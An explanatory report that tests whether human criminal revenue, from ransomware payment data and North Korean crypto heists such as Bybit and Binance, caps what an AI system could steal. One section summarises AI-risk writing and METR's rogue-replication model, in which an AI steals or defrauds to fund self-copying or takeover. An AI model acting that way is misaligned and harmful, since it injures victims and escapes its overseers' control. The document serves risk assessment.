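# Revenue of the largest criminal enterprises as a ceiling on AI theft and fraud

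## The ceiling argument and the figures it rests on

Online theft, extortion and fraud bring in billions of dollars a year, and a few organisations take a large part of it. Ransomware gangs lock companies' files and demand money to release them. Hackers who work for the North Korean government steal from cryptocurrency exchanges. Other groups run scam compounds, guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people online. Police forces, academics and private analysts have spent years estimating what these enterprises take. AI systems can now write persuasive messages and break into computers, so these estimates are also a starting point for working out how much money such a system could take by the same means.

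An illicit AI operation is an AI system, or a group of them, that gets money by theft, extortion or fraud, whether on a criminal's orders or on its own account. The ceiling argument is the view that human criminal income marks roughly the most that such an operation could get. In steps:

1. Skilled people, some of them with a state behind them, have long tried to steal as much as they can.
2. The most that any of them has taken is a known sum.
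3. An AI system would face the same victims, the same defences and the same trouble with cash-out, the step that turns stolen assets into money a thief can spend.
4. Therefore the AI system's takings would be of the same order as the human record, which is to say within a factor of about ten.

The argument depends on Premise 1 more than it seems to, because if nobody had tried very hard, the record would not show what is possible. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the premise some support. It collects experts' arguments about how much AI would help attackers, including the argument that criminals have already refined ransomware through about ten years of trial and error, which leaves AI less to improve. Premise 3 is more open to dispute. An AI system might have a much lower cost per attempt (what it costs a criminal to pursue one possible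 victim) and so target people whom no gang has found worth pursuing.

### What the sums count

Premise 2 speaks of a known sum, but the sums in circulation measure different things.

| Term | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Gross takings | The value that leaves the victims' hands, before freezes, recoveries and laundering costs |
| Net proceeds | What the criminal can still spend after freezes, recoveries and laundering costs |
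| Damages | All the losses a crime causes, including repair and defence; usually far larger than gross takings |
| Enterprise takings | The gross takings of one organisation in one year |
| Sector total | The gross takings of everyone in one line of crime in one year |

Cryptocurrency theft in 2025 shows how a sector total differs from one enterprise's takings. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, put the sector total at $3.4 billion and North Korea's takings at $2.02 billion, according to 24 Chasa's *Севернокорейски хакери откраднаха 2 млрд. долара в крипто* (2025). About $1.5 billion of North Korea's sum came from a single theft, from the exchange Bybit. Analysts call sums like these heavy-tailed, meaning that a few cases make up most of the total. Gross takings and net proceeds can differ just as much. Binance and its partners soon froze about $3 billion of the roughly $6.36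 billion that left the exchange in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Where Did Binance's $6.3 Billion Go* (2026).

The most serious of these mistakes is confusing damages with takings. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimated that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Criminals collectively receive only part of that money. About $100 billion is what organisations spend on defence. Another $200 billion is business losses, which include both money that criminals got and the bills for consultants, new software, replacement equipment and lawyers. Only the last $200 billion, the direct losses of individuals, consists entirely of money that went to criminals, and a great many separate fraudsters share it.

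Replacing North Korea's $2.02 billion with $500 billion in premise 2 would raise the supposed ceiling about 250-fold, even though the amount stolen would be the same. Lukosiute and her co-authors were instead estimating how large a rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion in damage, the point at which some AI companies say they would need stronger safeguards. Their central estimate is about 20%. Damages are the right measure for that question because victims bear the repair costs no matter who receives the ransom.

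### Ransomware, exchanges and blockchain tracing

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that they can't be opened without a key the attackers hold. The attackers break into an organisation's network, often copy confidential data, encrypt the files, and then demand payment for the key and for a promise not to publish the data. The victim can pay or rebuild from backups, if it has any. A gang's gross takings are the number of victims, times the share who pay (the payment rate), times the average payment. AI could in principle raise any of the three. The experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* disagreed sharply about the chance of getting paid. Some thought that AI would find more in the stolen data to pressure victims with, and would negotiate better in languages the attackers speak badly. Others answered that company policy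 often determines whether a victim pays, and that law enforcement has professional negotiators who are far better than any AI.

Cryptocurrency is digital money recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Whoever has the secret key to an address can move the money held there, and no bank can reverse the transfer. A cryptocurrency exchange is a company through which customers buy, sell and store these assets. It usually holds the keys for them, which puts the savings of millions of people in one place. Binance, the largest, reported 335 million registered users and about $162.8 billion in custody for 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026). An exchange keeps part of its holdings in hot wallets, which stay online to serve daily withdrawals, and a thief who gains control of the system that approves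 withdrawals can empty them in minutes. Many customers hold stablecoins, tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, and the companies that issue them can still freeze them at a given address after a theft.

Blockchain analysts attribute addresses to a criminal group, for instance from ransom notes or victims' reports, and then add up the payments to those addresses on the public ledger. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that this method counts everything that flows into a known criminal wallet as crime and misses whatever criminals collect in other ways. Attribution also varies between firms. For 2025, Chainalysis counted $3.4 billion in stolen cryptocurrency, while TRM Labs, as quoted in The Korea Times, counted $2.9 billion over nearly 150 attacks. Sources also differ on North Korea's previous record year for theft. 24 Chasa gives $1.3 billion, but Finance.ua's *Хакери з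 КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році* (2026), which also draws on Chainalysis, gives $1.65 billion for 2022. The "known sum" in premise 2 is therefore an estimate, though errors of this size matter little to an argument about orders of magnitude.

### Record, sector total and structural limit

A ceiling on criminal takings may be a past record, a sector total or a structural limit, and each requires different assumptions.

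A past theft of $1.5 billion shows that thieves can take at least that much. Treating the record as a ceiling requires a further assumption, that able people have tried to exceed it for so long that a much larger theft would already have happened if it were possible. In some fields that is a good inference. Enormous numbers of people have tried to run 100 metres as fast as they can, and the record moves by hundredths of a second, so nobody expects the next champion to halve it.

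Large thefts have not followed that pattern. The usual benchmark outside cryptocurrency is the $1 billion that Saddam Hussein took from Iraq's central bank in 2003, which Antena 3's *O unitate de hackeri de elită și un laptop compromis* compares with the recent cases. Hackers passed that figure 22 years later. Within cryptocurrency, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed the $624 million theft from the Ronin Network as the largest hack as of March 2022. The Bybit theft of 2025 was about 2.4 times as large, and the Binance theft was more than four times the size of the Bybit theft. Each increase is within the factor of ten that the argument allows, but together they slightly exceed it in under five years. A ceiling set in 2022 at ten times the Ronin theft would therefore have been slightly too low for 2026, even for thefts by humans.

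The total revenue of a criminal sector is a higher ceiling than the revenue of any single organisation. Under this version of the argument, an illicit AI operation might displace every rival in a line of crime but could not enlarge the business. The argument no longer depends on any single organisation's record, but it does require a strong form of premise 3, that criminals already take nearly all the money they could get from the available victims. For cryptocurrency theft, that has turned out to be false. Finance.ua, using TRM Labs' data, puts North Korea's takings for 2026 at $7.4 billion, more than twice what Chainalysis counted for all cryptocurrency thieves worldwide the year before.

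A structural limit comes from the way a crime works, and it would hold even if nobody had ever attempted the crime. It needs neither premise 1 nor premise 2, and only the part of premise 3 that says the limiting feature constrains an AI system as it does a person. For example, a thief cannot take more from an exchange than the exchange holds. That limit is certain but very loose, since Binance's reported custody was about 26 times what the thieves took. The amount in hot wallets is a much tighter limit, but the exchange can change how much it keeps there.

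Several of the experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* argued that ransomware attackers already fit their demands to the size of the victim, because a larger demand may make the company shut down. Others expected stronger AI to find new ways to extract money, leading to "much higher ceilings". If victims already pay as much as they can, AI changes little, but if gangs now settle for less because they lack skill, past ransoms are a poor guide to what a better extortionist would get.

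### Theft and fraud in writing on AI risk

Writers on AI risk have long named theft as one way a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could fund its plans, but they seldom estimate how much it could steal. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide readership, sets out six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group, summarises the chapter. It lists stealing "hardware, money and infrastructure" as a use of hacking and making money honestly as a use of economic productivity, but gives no figure for either. Bostrom defines a superpower as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. This in effect assumes that premise 3 is false, since defences that hold against human thieves would not hold against such a system.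 The post also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

Holden Karnofsky's argument relies far less on theft. In his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines several hundred million copies of a human-level AI earning money by quantitative trading and research until their "virtual economy" is at least as big as the human one. They hack to get servers and places to hide. He mentions stealing only in a footnote, where individual systems are occasionally caught trying it. In this scenario, a ceiling on criminal income hardly matters because lawful work pays so much better.

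Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, comes closest to the terms of the ceiling argument. He lists stealing alongside investing, selling products and gaining influence over wealthy people as ways an AI system could get money. He declines to estimate an amount because it depends on the system's starting position, its capabilities, and the constraints and competition it meets. He adds that a system skilled at hacking would have to beat the defences of its own time, which AI may have improved. This counts against premise 3 from the opposite direction, since an illicit AI operation could face harder targets than today's gangs do. Carlsmith also thinks it plausible that deployed AI systems will steal money, and that people will contain them and then introduce new laws and safeguards.

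*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that an AI let loose without safeguards could copy the methods of rogue states, and cites the billions North Korea has "siphoned" through intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a threat model in which an AI makes money, buys computing power with it and copies itself. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes the first step of that model as earning money "through freelance work or cybercrime".

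*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024), which Longterm Wiki reproduces, later gave a figure. METR's researchers had at first expected AI agents to struggle for revenue, but changed their minds. Their example was business email compromise, in which a criminal poses by email as a manager or supplier and gets an employee to send a payment. They calculated that AI agents with 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The 5% is an illustrative assumption, applied to a sector total of at least several billion dollars. The result is well below North Korea's takings in 2025, but METR offered it as a reason to think that lack of money would not stop AI agents from multiplying into the thousands or millions. For that threat model, a ceiling set at the human record would therefore be too high to be useful.

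## Ransomware income, traced through payment records

Ransomware leaves better financial records than most crimes. Victims nearly always pay in bitcoin, which analysts can trace, and many payments also pass through a bank or exchange that has to report them. Chainalysis compiles yearly totals by tracing payments on the blockchain, and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, does so by adding up the reports it receives from financial firms.

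### Two counts of the same money

Chainalysis's total for any year rises after publication as the firm identifies more addresses that belong to gangs. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), it counted $813.55 million for 2024. A year later, in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), it raised that to $892 million. Its first count for 2025 is $820 million, and it expects that total to approach or pass $900 million.

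FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* draws on the reports that American financial firms must file when a transaction looks suspicious. Analysts collected the reports that mentioned ransomware and that FinCEN received between January 2022 and 1 February 2025. They checked for duplicates and false positives, removed unrelated sums, and sorted the rest by the date of the attack. This left 7,395 reports on 4,194 incidents, with more than $2.1 billion in payments over three years.

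| Year of attack or payment | Chainalysis, earlier count | Chainalysis, later count | FinCEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $567 million | – | about $620 million |
| 2023 | about $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion | about $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $814 million | $892 million | $734 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | may pass $900 million | – |

The FinCEN figure for 2022 is calculated from the 77% rise that the bureau reports for 2023. The bureau's yearly figures add up to about $2.45 billion, about 17% more than the $2.1 billion in its summary, so the series is accurate only to within roughly that margin.

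Chainalysis can't count payments to addresses that nobody has linked to a gang, and its 2025 report left out Monero, a cryptocurrency built to hide who pays whom. The Monero omission looks small, because FinCEN's data show about $25.8 million in Monero payments over three years, against roughly $2.0 billion in bitcoin. FinCEN misses any ransom that no reporting firm noticed, which probably includes many paid outside the United States. It also counts some attempted payments that may never have gone through.

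The FinCEN and Chainalysis counts both peak in 2023 and fall by about a third in 2024 (33% for FinCEN, 35% on Chainalysis's first count). They aren't wholly independent, because FinCEN also uses some blockchain analysis, and both could miss a ransom that the victim hid from everyone. Still, their agreement makes a tenfold error very unlikely. Ransomware gangs together take something like $1 billion a year. The 2025 total is below those for 2020 and 2021, so the trade isn't growing much either (Infosecurity Magazine, *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*).

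### Victims, payers and payments

The sector's income, like a single gang's, is the number of victims times the share who pay times the average payment. Gangs claimed nearly 8,000 victims in 2025. Chainalysis puts the payment rate at 28%, which implies about 2,240 payers, and dividing $820 million among them gives an average of about $366,000. The median payment was $59,556, about a sixth of the average, so a small number of large ransoms brought in much of the money.

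For 2024, the same calculation starts with a third fewer claimed victims than in 2025 but a much higher payment rate, which was 62.8% according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*, or 63.8% according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, both reporting Chainalysis's data. At the lower rate, about 3,350 victims paid an average of $266,000. On these numbers, gangs in 2025 had a third fewer payers than in 2024 but got a good deal more from each.

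That story depends on the victim count, which comes from leak sites, where gangs name victims to put pressure on them. Companies that refuse to pay usually appear there, but those that pay at once may never be listed. Chainalysis warns that a listing does not show that the victim failed to pay. Allan Liska of the security firm Recorded Future told Chainalysis that as many as 68% of the victims on LockBit's site at one stage were repeated or invented, as the gang tried to look active after police disrupted it. More than 100 organisations appeared on two or more sites in 2024.

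Trackers' totals also differ. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 6,256 victims in the first half of 2026. NSB Cyber's *Frontline Insights* (2026) counts 2,074 claims in the second quarter, 6.6% fewer than in the first, or about 4,300 for the half-year. Both firms report a rise of about 45% from a year earlier, Flashpoint for the half-year and NSB Cyber for the second quarter. Leak sites therefore seem fairly reliable for tracking the trend in gangs' claims but unreliable for estimating how many organisations they hit.

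If gangs pad their lists, the payment rate falls even if victims behave the same way. Chainalysis's own work shows some sign of this. According to its 2025 report, less than half of the incidents recorded in 2024 led to payment, which is inconsistent with 62.8%. Coveware, a firm that handles extortion cases for victims, knows which of its clients paid. The quarterly rates in Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) average about 30% for 2024 and 24% for 2025, a fall of a fifth rather than more than half. If this is the true change and attacks really rose by 50%, the number of payers rose by about 19% and the average payment fell by about 23%. Only the total is reliable, because whether gangs in 2025 took larger sums from fewer victims or smaller sums from more victims depends on which payment rate is right.

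The jump in the median payment, from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556, also needs careful interpretation. According to Chainalysis, payments in 2024 clustered at under $1,000, around $10,000 and above $100,000. When a median lies between clusters like these, a modest change in which gangs are busiest can move it a long way. This explains the jump better than a few very high payments would, since a few outliers hardly move a median. Jackie Koven of Chainalysis had suggested those payments as the probable cause, rather than a return to targeting big companies, in The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*.

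A survey by the security company Sophos, *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), seems to contradict all of this. It covered 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Attackers had encrypted data in 56% of cases, and 48% of the organisations with encrypted data paid. The 48% excludes organisations that stopped the attack before their data was encrypted. Among all the organisations hit, about 27% (48% of 56%) paid to recover encrypted data.

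That is almost the same as Chainalysis's 28%, but the match is partly coincidence, because Sophos includes failed attacks, which rarely reach a leak site, and Chainalysis includes claims that gangs made up. Sophos also surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, so its median payment of $769,000 is a poor guide to what small businesses pay. Larger firms that lose access to their data pay at least as often. In an enterprise edition of the survey, just over half of them paid, and the median payment was $1.54 million, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026).

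At the other extreme, DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) reports a payment rate of just under 9% for January to August 2026, using data from the tracker Ransomnews. The rate covers only victims whose decision became public. Companies often disclose that they refused to pay, but have strong reasons not to disclose a payment.

| Source | Whom it counts | Share who paid |
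|---|---|---|
| Sophos, 2026 | Organisations whose data attackers encrypted | 48% |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Victims that gangs claimed | 28% |
| Sophos, 2026 (calculated) | All organisations that gangs attacked | about 27% |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Its own clients | 19% |
| Ransomnews, January to August 2026 | Victims whose decision became public | just under 9% |

### Why more attacks brought no more money

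Chainalysis's main finding for 2025 is that claimed attacks rose by 50% while income fell by 8%. The 8% fall compares the first count for 2025 with a 2024 figure that had since been revised upward. The first counts were $814 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025, a rise of 1%. Income was therefore flat, and it is unclear why so many more attacks did not increase it.

Break-ins were plentiful, so whatever holds ransomware income down comes after them, when the gang has to get the victim to pay. Criminals called initial access brokers sell entry to networks they have already broken into. Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm, told Chainalysis that the average price of this access fell from about $1,427 at the start of 2023 to $439 at the start of 2026, partly because of automation and AI-assisted tools. Brokers received about $14 million in 2025, under 2% of what ransomware gangs took.

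Victims have become less willing to pay for a promise to delete stolen data. A victim whose files are encrypted pays for a key and can check at once that it works, but a victim whose files are only copied pays for an assurance of deletion that nobody can verify. When British and American investigators got into LockBit's systems in February 2024, they found data that the gang had claimed to delete after payment. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes how customers of the software company Klue kept receiving threats from a separate criminal group in June 2026, after a payment had reportedly been made to have their data deleted. Only 15% of Coveware's clients who faced data theft alone paid in the second quarter of 2026. The lack of a verifiable guarantee explains well why extortion based on data theft alone is weak, but it explains less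 about encryption, where victims get a key they can use.

Better recovery is the most common explanation for the rest, but Sophos's surveys support it only in part. The share of organisations that restored encrypted data from backups rose from 54% in the 2025 survey to 66% in 2026, but the share that paid barely moved, from 49% to 48%, and was only 26% in the 2020 survey. Early detection seems to have reduced gangs' income more than backups did. Attackers managed to encrypt data in 70% of attacks in the 2024 survey and 50% in the 2025 survey. Multiplying these rates by the share of organisations that paid after encryption gives the share of all organisations hit that paid, which fell from about 39% to about 24%. The 2025 survey mostly covers attacks made in 2024, the year income dropped.

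Police action had a large effect on particular gangs. Payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024. BlackCat, which American police had disrupted in December 2023, closed in early 2024 in an exit scam, keeping money it owed its partners. Chainalysis put the whole sector's income for the first half of 2024 at $459.8 million, 2.4% more than a year earlier. Without a single payment of $75 million, it would have been about 14% lower than the year before.

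In FinCEN's data, reported incidents fell by only 2% in 2024, from 1,512 to 1,476, while payments fell by 33%, so the average payment per incident dropped from about $730,000 to about $500,000. Payments fell because police removed gangs that could collect very large ransoms, and no successor quickly took their place. Lizzie Cookson of Coveware told Chainalysis that the newcomers tend to attack small and mid-sized companies and demand less.

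Other gangs hired the people whom the police had displaced. LockBit fell from first to 35th in the ranking in Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025*, which suggests that Akira and Play, in second and third place, gained from taking in its partners. The trade has since fragmented. The ten most active groups accounted for 71% of listed victims in the first quarter of 2026 and 49% in the third, when 117 groups were active, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). Victims of small, new gangs have no track record by which to judge whether paying will work. Fragmentation also makes income harder to trace, so some may be missing from the totals for now. Chainalysis raised its 2024 figure by about 10%, compared with 14% for 2023, so the revisions so far don't suggest that much is missing.

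Ransomware gangs already fit their demands to the victim, so they probably can't easily raise their income by asking for more. In Sophos's survey, the median demand was $140,000 for organisations with revenue under $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion. Victims seem less likely to pay when gangs ask for too much. In the Ransomnews data, the median demand that victims rejected was $700,000, and the median in cases that ended in payment was $250,000. Larger companies may refuse more often, so the comparison doesn't prove that a smaller demand would have worked. Akira, which generally asks for less, gets paid more often than average, according to Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025).

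The plateau has more than one cause. Early detection and the loss of the big gangs best fit the drop in 2024, and distrust of gangs' promises helps to explain why so much data theft in 2025 brought in so little money.

The plateau may not have lasted through 2026. Chainalysis usually publishes its first total early in the following year, so there is no full count yet. The average payment by Coveware's clients rose from $591,988 in the last quarter of 2025 to $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to just over $1 million in the third. Much of the rise came from one gang, Silent Ransom, which stole confidential client files from prominent law firms by phoning staff or walking into their offices posing as IT support. The median payment in the second quarter was only $150,000. If Coveware's clients are typical, the total for 2026 will be higher than for 2025, and a few dozen victims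 could account for most of the difference.

### What the largest gangs took

Most large gangs work by ransomware-as-a-service. A core group writes the software and runs the leak site, and partners called affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. A gang's takings are therefore spread over many people. FinCEN's figures for 2022 to 2024 give the best comparison between gangs:

| Gang | Incidents | Total payments | Median payment |
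|---|---|---|---|
| BlackCat | 353 | $395.3 million | $258,896 |
| LockBit | 353 | $252.4 million | $156,880 |
| Black Basta | 171 | $137.7 million | $350,000 |
| Akira | 376 | $120.9 million | about $160,000 |
| Hive | 77 | $96.3 million | $411,283 |

These figures are minimums for gangs with many victims outside the United States. They also cover three years, while the enterprise revenue figures cover one. BlackCat's total averages about $130 million a year over the whole period, or a little under $200 million a year if the gang collected nearly all the money before it disappeared in early 2024. BlackCat took more than three times as much as Akira from slightly fewer incidents, so the difference comes from larger ransoms.

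The largest ransomware payment known when Chainalysis published its 2025 report was $75 million, which one victim paid to a gang called Dark Angels in the first half of 2024. That was about 9% of the initial count of ransomware payments for the whole year. Sophos excludes demands of $40 million or more from its averages as outliers, which is sensible for describing a typical victim but would be a mistake when estimating the most a gang can take, because sums this large make up so much of the total.

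All of these figures are small by the standards of cryptocurrency theft. BlackCat at its peak took around a tenth of what North Korea stole in 2025. The entire ransomware trade took $1.25 billion in 2023, its record year, which is less than the Bybit theft alone. An extortionist gets paid only if the victim agrees, and most victims now refuse, whereas a thief who controls an exchange's wallets can take the money without anyone's agreement.

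## Cryptocurrency heists by North Korea, case by case

North Korea's government is under heavy international sanctions and uses stolen cryptocurrency to help pay for its weapons. American agencies call the unit behind its largest thefts TraderTraitor, a name they made public in a joint warning in April 2022. Researchers usually describe it as part of the Lazarus Group, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who is TraderTraitor, The North Korean Hacking Unit*. The unit's members identify employees of a cryptocurrency company who can move its money, win their trust, often by posing as recruiters, and then use their computers to send the company's assets to themselves. They seldom attack a blockchain's cryptography.

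### Yearly takings from 2017 to 2026

TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* reports about $12.8 billion stolen in 100 thefts from 2017 to 30 October 2026, including $7.4 billion in 2026. Chainalysis's total is at least $6.75 billion, according to The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say*, but it stops at the end of 2025. TRM's total up to that point is about $5.4 billion, so Chainalysis's is about a quarter higher.

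| Period | TRM Labs | Chainalysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | about $1.4 billion (calculated) | about $400 million in 2021 alone |
| 2022 | $850 million | $1.65–1.7 billion |
| 2023 | $600–700 million | – |
| 2024 | nearly $800 million | about $1.34 billion |
| 2025 | about $1.7 billion (calculated) | $2.02 billion |
| Total to the end of 2025 | about $5.4 billion | at least $6.75 billion |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | – |

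TRM's figures for 2022 and 2023 come from The Daily Hodl (2024). The 2025 figure is North Korea's 64% share of all cryptocurrency theft (crypto.news, 2026) multiplied by the year's total of $2.7 billion, from TRM Labs' *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft*. Chainalysis's 2024 figure is calculated from a 51% rise to $2.02 billion, which Fortune (2026) reports from the security company CrowdStrike.

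The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about who committed particular thefts. For 2024, TRM counted only attacks that it could attribute to North Korea with at least moderate confidence, according to its *Category deep-dive*. TRM Labs' *Inside North Korea's Crypto Heists* (2023) argued that reports putting North Korea's total since 2018 as high as $3 billion probably included several large hacks by others. The number of thefts also fits a disagreement over attribution. TRM lists 100 in nearly ten years, whereas the higher count for 2024 includes 47 in that year alone, according to Cryptonews' *CZ Warns of Advanced North Korean Hackers Posing as Job Candidates*.

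Chainalysis and TRM differ most on 2022, when Chainalysis's first figure of $1.7 billion (reported in OCCRP's *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea*) was twice TRM's. Single thefts that year were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so a few disputed cases could explain the gap. The gaps for 2022, 2024 and 2025 add up to more than the difference between the two totals, so TRM must count slightly more than Chainalysis over the remaining years.

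Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, put the minimum total at roughly $13.5 billion after the Binance theft. He seems to have added the two largest thefts of autumn 2026 to Chainalysis's total, so his figure appears to leave out two others from April. Adding TRM's whole figure for 2026 to Chainalysis's total instead gives about $14.2 billion. If the attributions are right, North Korea has taken between about $13 billion and $14 billion since 2017, over half of it in 2026.

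The yearly dollar totals also depend on the price of cryptocurrency, since the same number of stolen coins is worth less when prices fall. TRM attributed much of the drop in theft during 2023 to falling prices, according to Fortune (2023).

### Ronin, DMM Bitcoin and Bybit

The first very large theft came in March 2022, when hackers took $625 million from the Ronin Network, a blockchain built for the game *Axie Infinity*. Many thefts that year hit bridges, which move assets between blockchains and hold a large pool of assets to back the transfers. North Korea's hackers have since turned towards companies, which they can enter by deceiving staff.

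DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, lost bitcoin worth $308 million in May 2024. SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024) reports that the FBI traced the theft to the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor. In March, a hacker posing as a recruiter had approached an employee of Ginco, which supplied wallet software to the exchange. The employee ran a supposed job test that contained malicious code. DMM Bitcoin later closed down.

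The hackers also reached Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, through a supplier. They compromised the laptop of a developer at a company whose platform Bybit used, and took about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to TraderTraitor within days. Little of the money could be blocked, and only about 3% was frozen, according to the analysis firm Elliptic, cited in Voice of America's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти*.

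### The Binance theft of October 2026

Binance's report on the theft, published on 3 November, describes a campaign that involved three engineers' computers and lasted longer than the first accounts suggested. Those accounts attributed the theft to one engineer's compromised laptop. The campaign began in June, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026), when a member of Binance's wallet development team downloaded a tampered tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned the roles of that employee and others on the team.

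In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fake company, met its supposed chief executive by video and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to get into the systems of two wallet developers, then waited nine days.

The first transfers left Binance at 20:05 UTC on 29 October. Most of the $6.36 billion was stolen in about 20 minutes, across ten blockchains, by TRM's count. Binance was still losing money nearly four hours after the first theft, according to Cybernews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 billion attack*.

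Estimates of the amount stolen from Binance vary by about 9%. Chainalysis first put it at $5.9 billion (Geo News, *Crypto platform Binance confirms major hack, more than $2.5bn frozen*, 2026), and Elliptic put it at $6.43 billion (The Block, *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin*, 2026). The thieves took many kinds of token, whose prices change by the minute, and bitcoin fell by nearly 5% on the news.

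TRM and Chainalysis blamed TraderTraitor within a day. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that the FBI did the same on 31 October and listed 628 addresses it wanted cryptocurrency companies to block. TRM said it relied on intelligence from the blockchain and elsewhere, and on a pattern it had seen in earlier North Korean thefts. The thieves funded a wallet in small amounts, prepared well ahead, gathered their approvals in advance and used them all in one burst. A careful imitator could copy that pattern, so the FBI's agreement adds some weight.

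North Korea denies stealing the money from Binance. Kim Yo Jong, a senior official and the sister of the country's leader, called the accusation "absurd rhetoric", according to KBC's *North Korea denies being behind record $6.3bn Binance hack*. Donald Trump told reporters on the day of the FBI's statement that "we don't know if it's North Korea", as Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026) reports. If the attribution were wrong, any ceiling on what thieves can take would still have to account for the theft, but North Korea's takings for 2026 would fall to about $1 billion.

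Freezes blocked far more of this money than they did after the Bybit theft. Elliptic calculated that 54% of the haul was in stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze. The thieves exchanged about $786 million of these for other assets before the issuers stopped them. Tether froze more than $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. Elliptic puts the total frozen or seized at $2.85 billion, or 44% of the theft. TRM puts it at nearly $2.7 billion, and reports from the first day gave close to $3 billion.

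Freezing the money doesn't return it to Binance. On 12 November the US Justice Department said it had court authority to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion of the frozen assets, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026). A judge usually then decides who has a legitimate claim, according to Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen* (2026). On 18 November a court in Abu Dhabi granted Binance a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion, which Binance wanted partly because some companies will not return frozen funds without such an order, according to The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Binance has covered its customers' losses from its own funds, so it bears the loss until it recovers the money.

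In the most recent report on the funds, *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (Reuters, 26 November), Howcroft wrote that about $2.85 billion remained frozen and that launderers were bringing some of the rest closer to cash-out. Three weeks earlier, Elliptic had judged that the thieves had turned only a "negligible amount" into spendable money. They can hope to keep at most the roughly $3.6 billion that nobody froze.

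### Claims that AI helped the thieves

Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques used against it, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). The attackers used the tool, which belonged to Binance, to get from one engineer's computer to two others. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* describes the cause as a flaw in the tool, which goes further than the company's statement. AI also served as bait, because the employee who downloaded the tampered software in June did so to install an AI coding tool.

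The claim that the thieves used AI comes mainly from TRM. Nick Carlsen, a senior investigator there, said TraderTraitor's new techniques suggest it is making ample use of AI, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*. TRM had been more cautious in April, after two large thefts from cryptocurrency trading and lending services, when it wrote that its analysts "have begun to speculate" about AI tools, as quoted in The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*. Both times, TRM inferred the use of AI from how new or complicated the attacks were, which is weak evidence because skilled people also invent new techniques.

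Elliptic rejected the idea that AI agents were moving the money after the theft. The thieves opened about one new wallet every 30 seconds and made a transaction every ten seconds. Elliptic said that ordinary automation software could do this, and that it had seen no sign of an AI agent making decisions.

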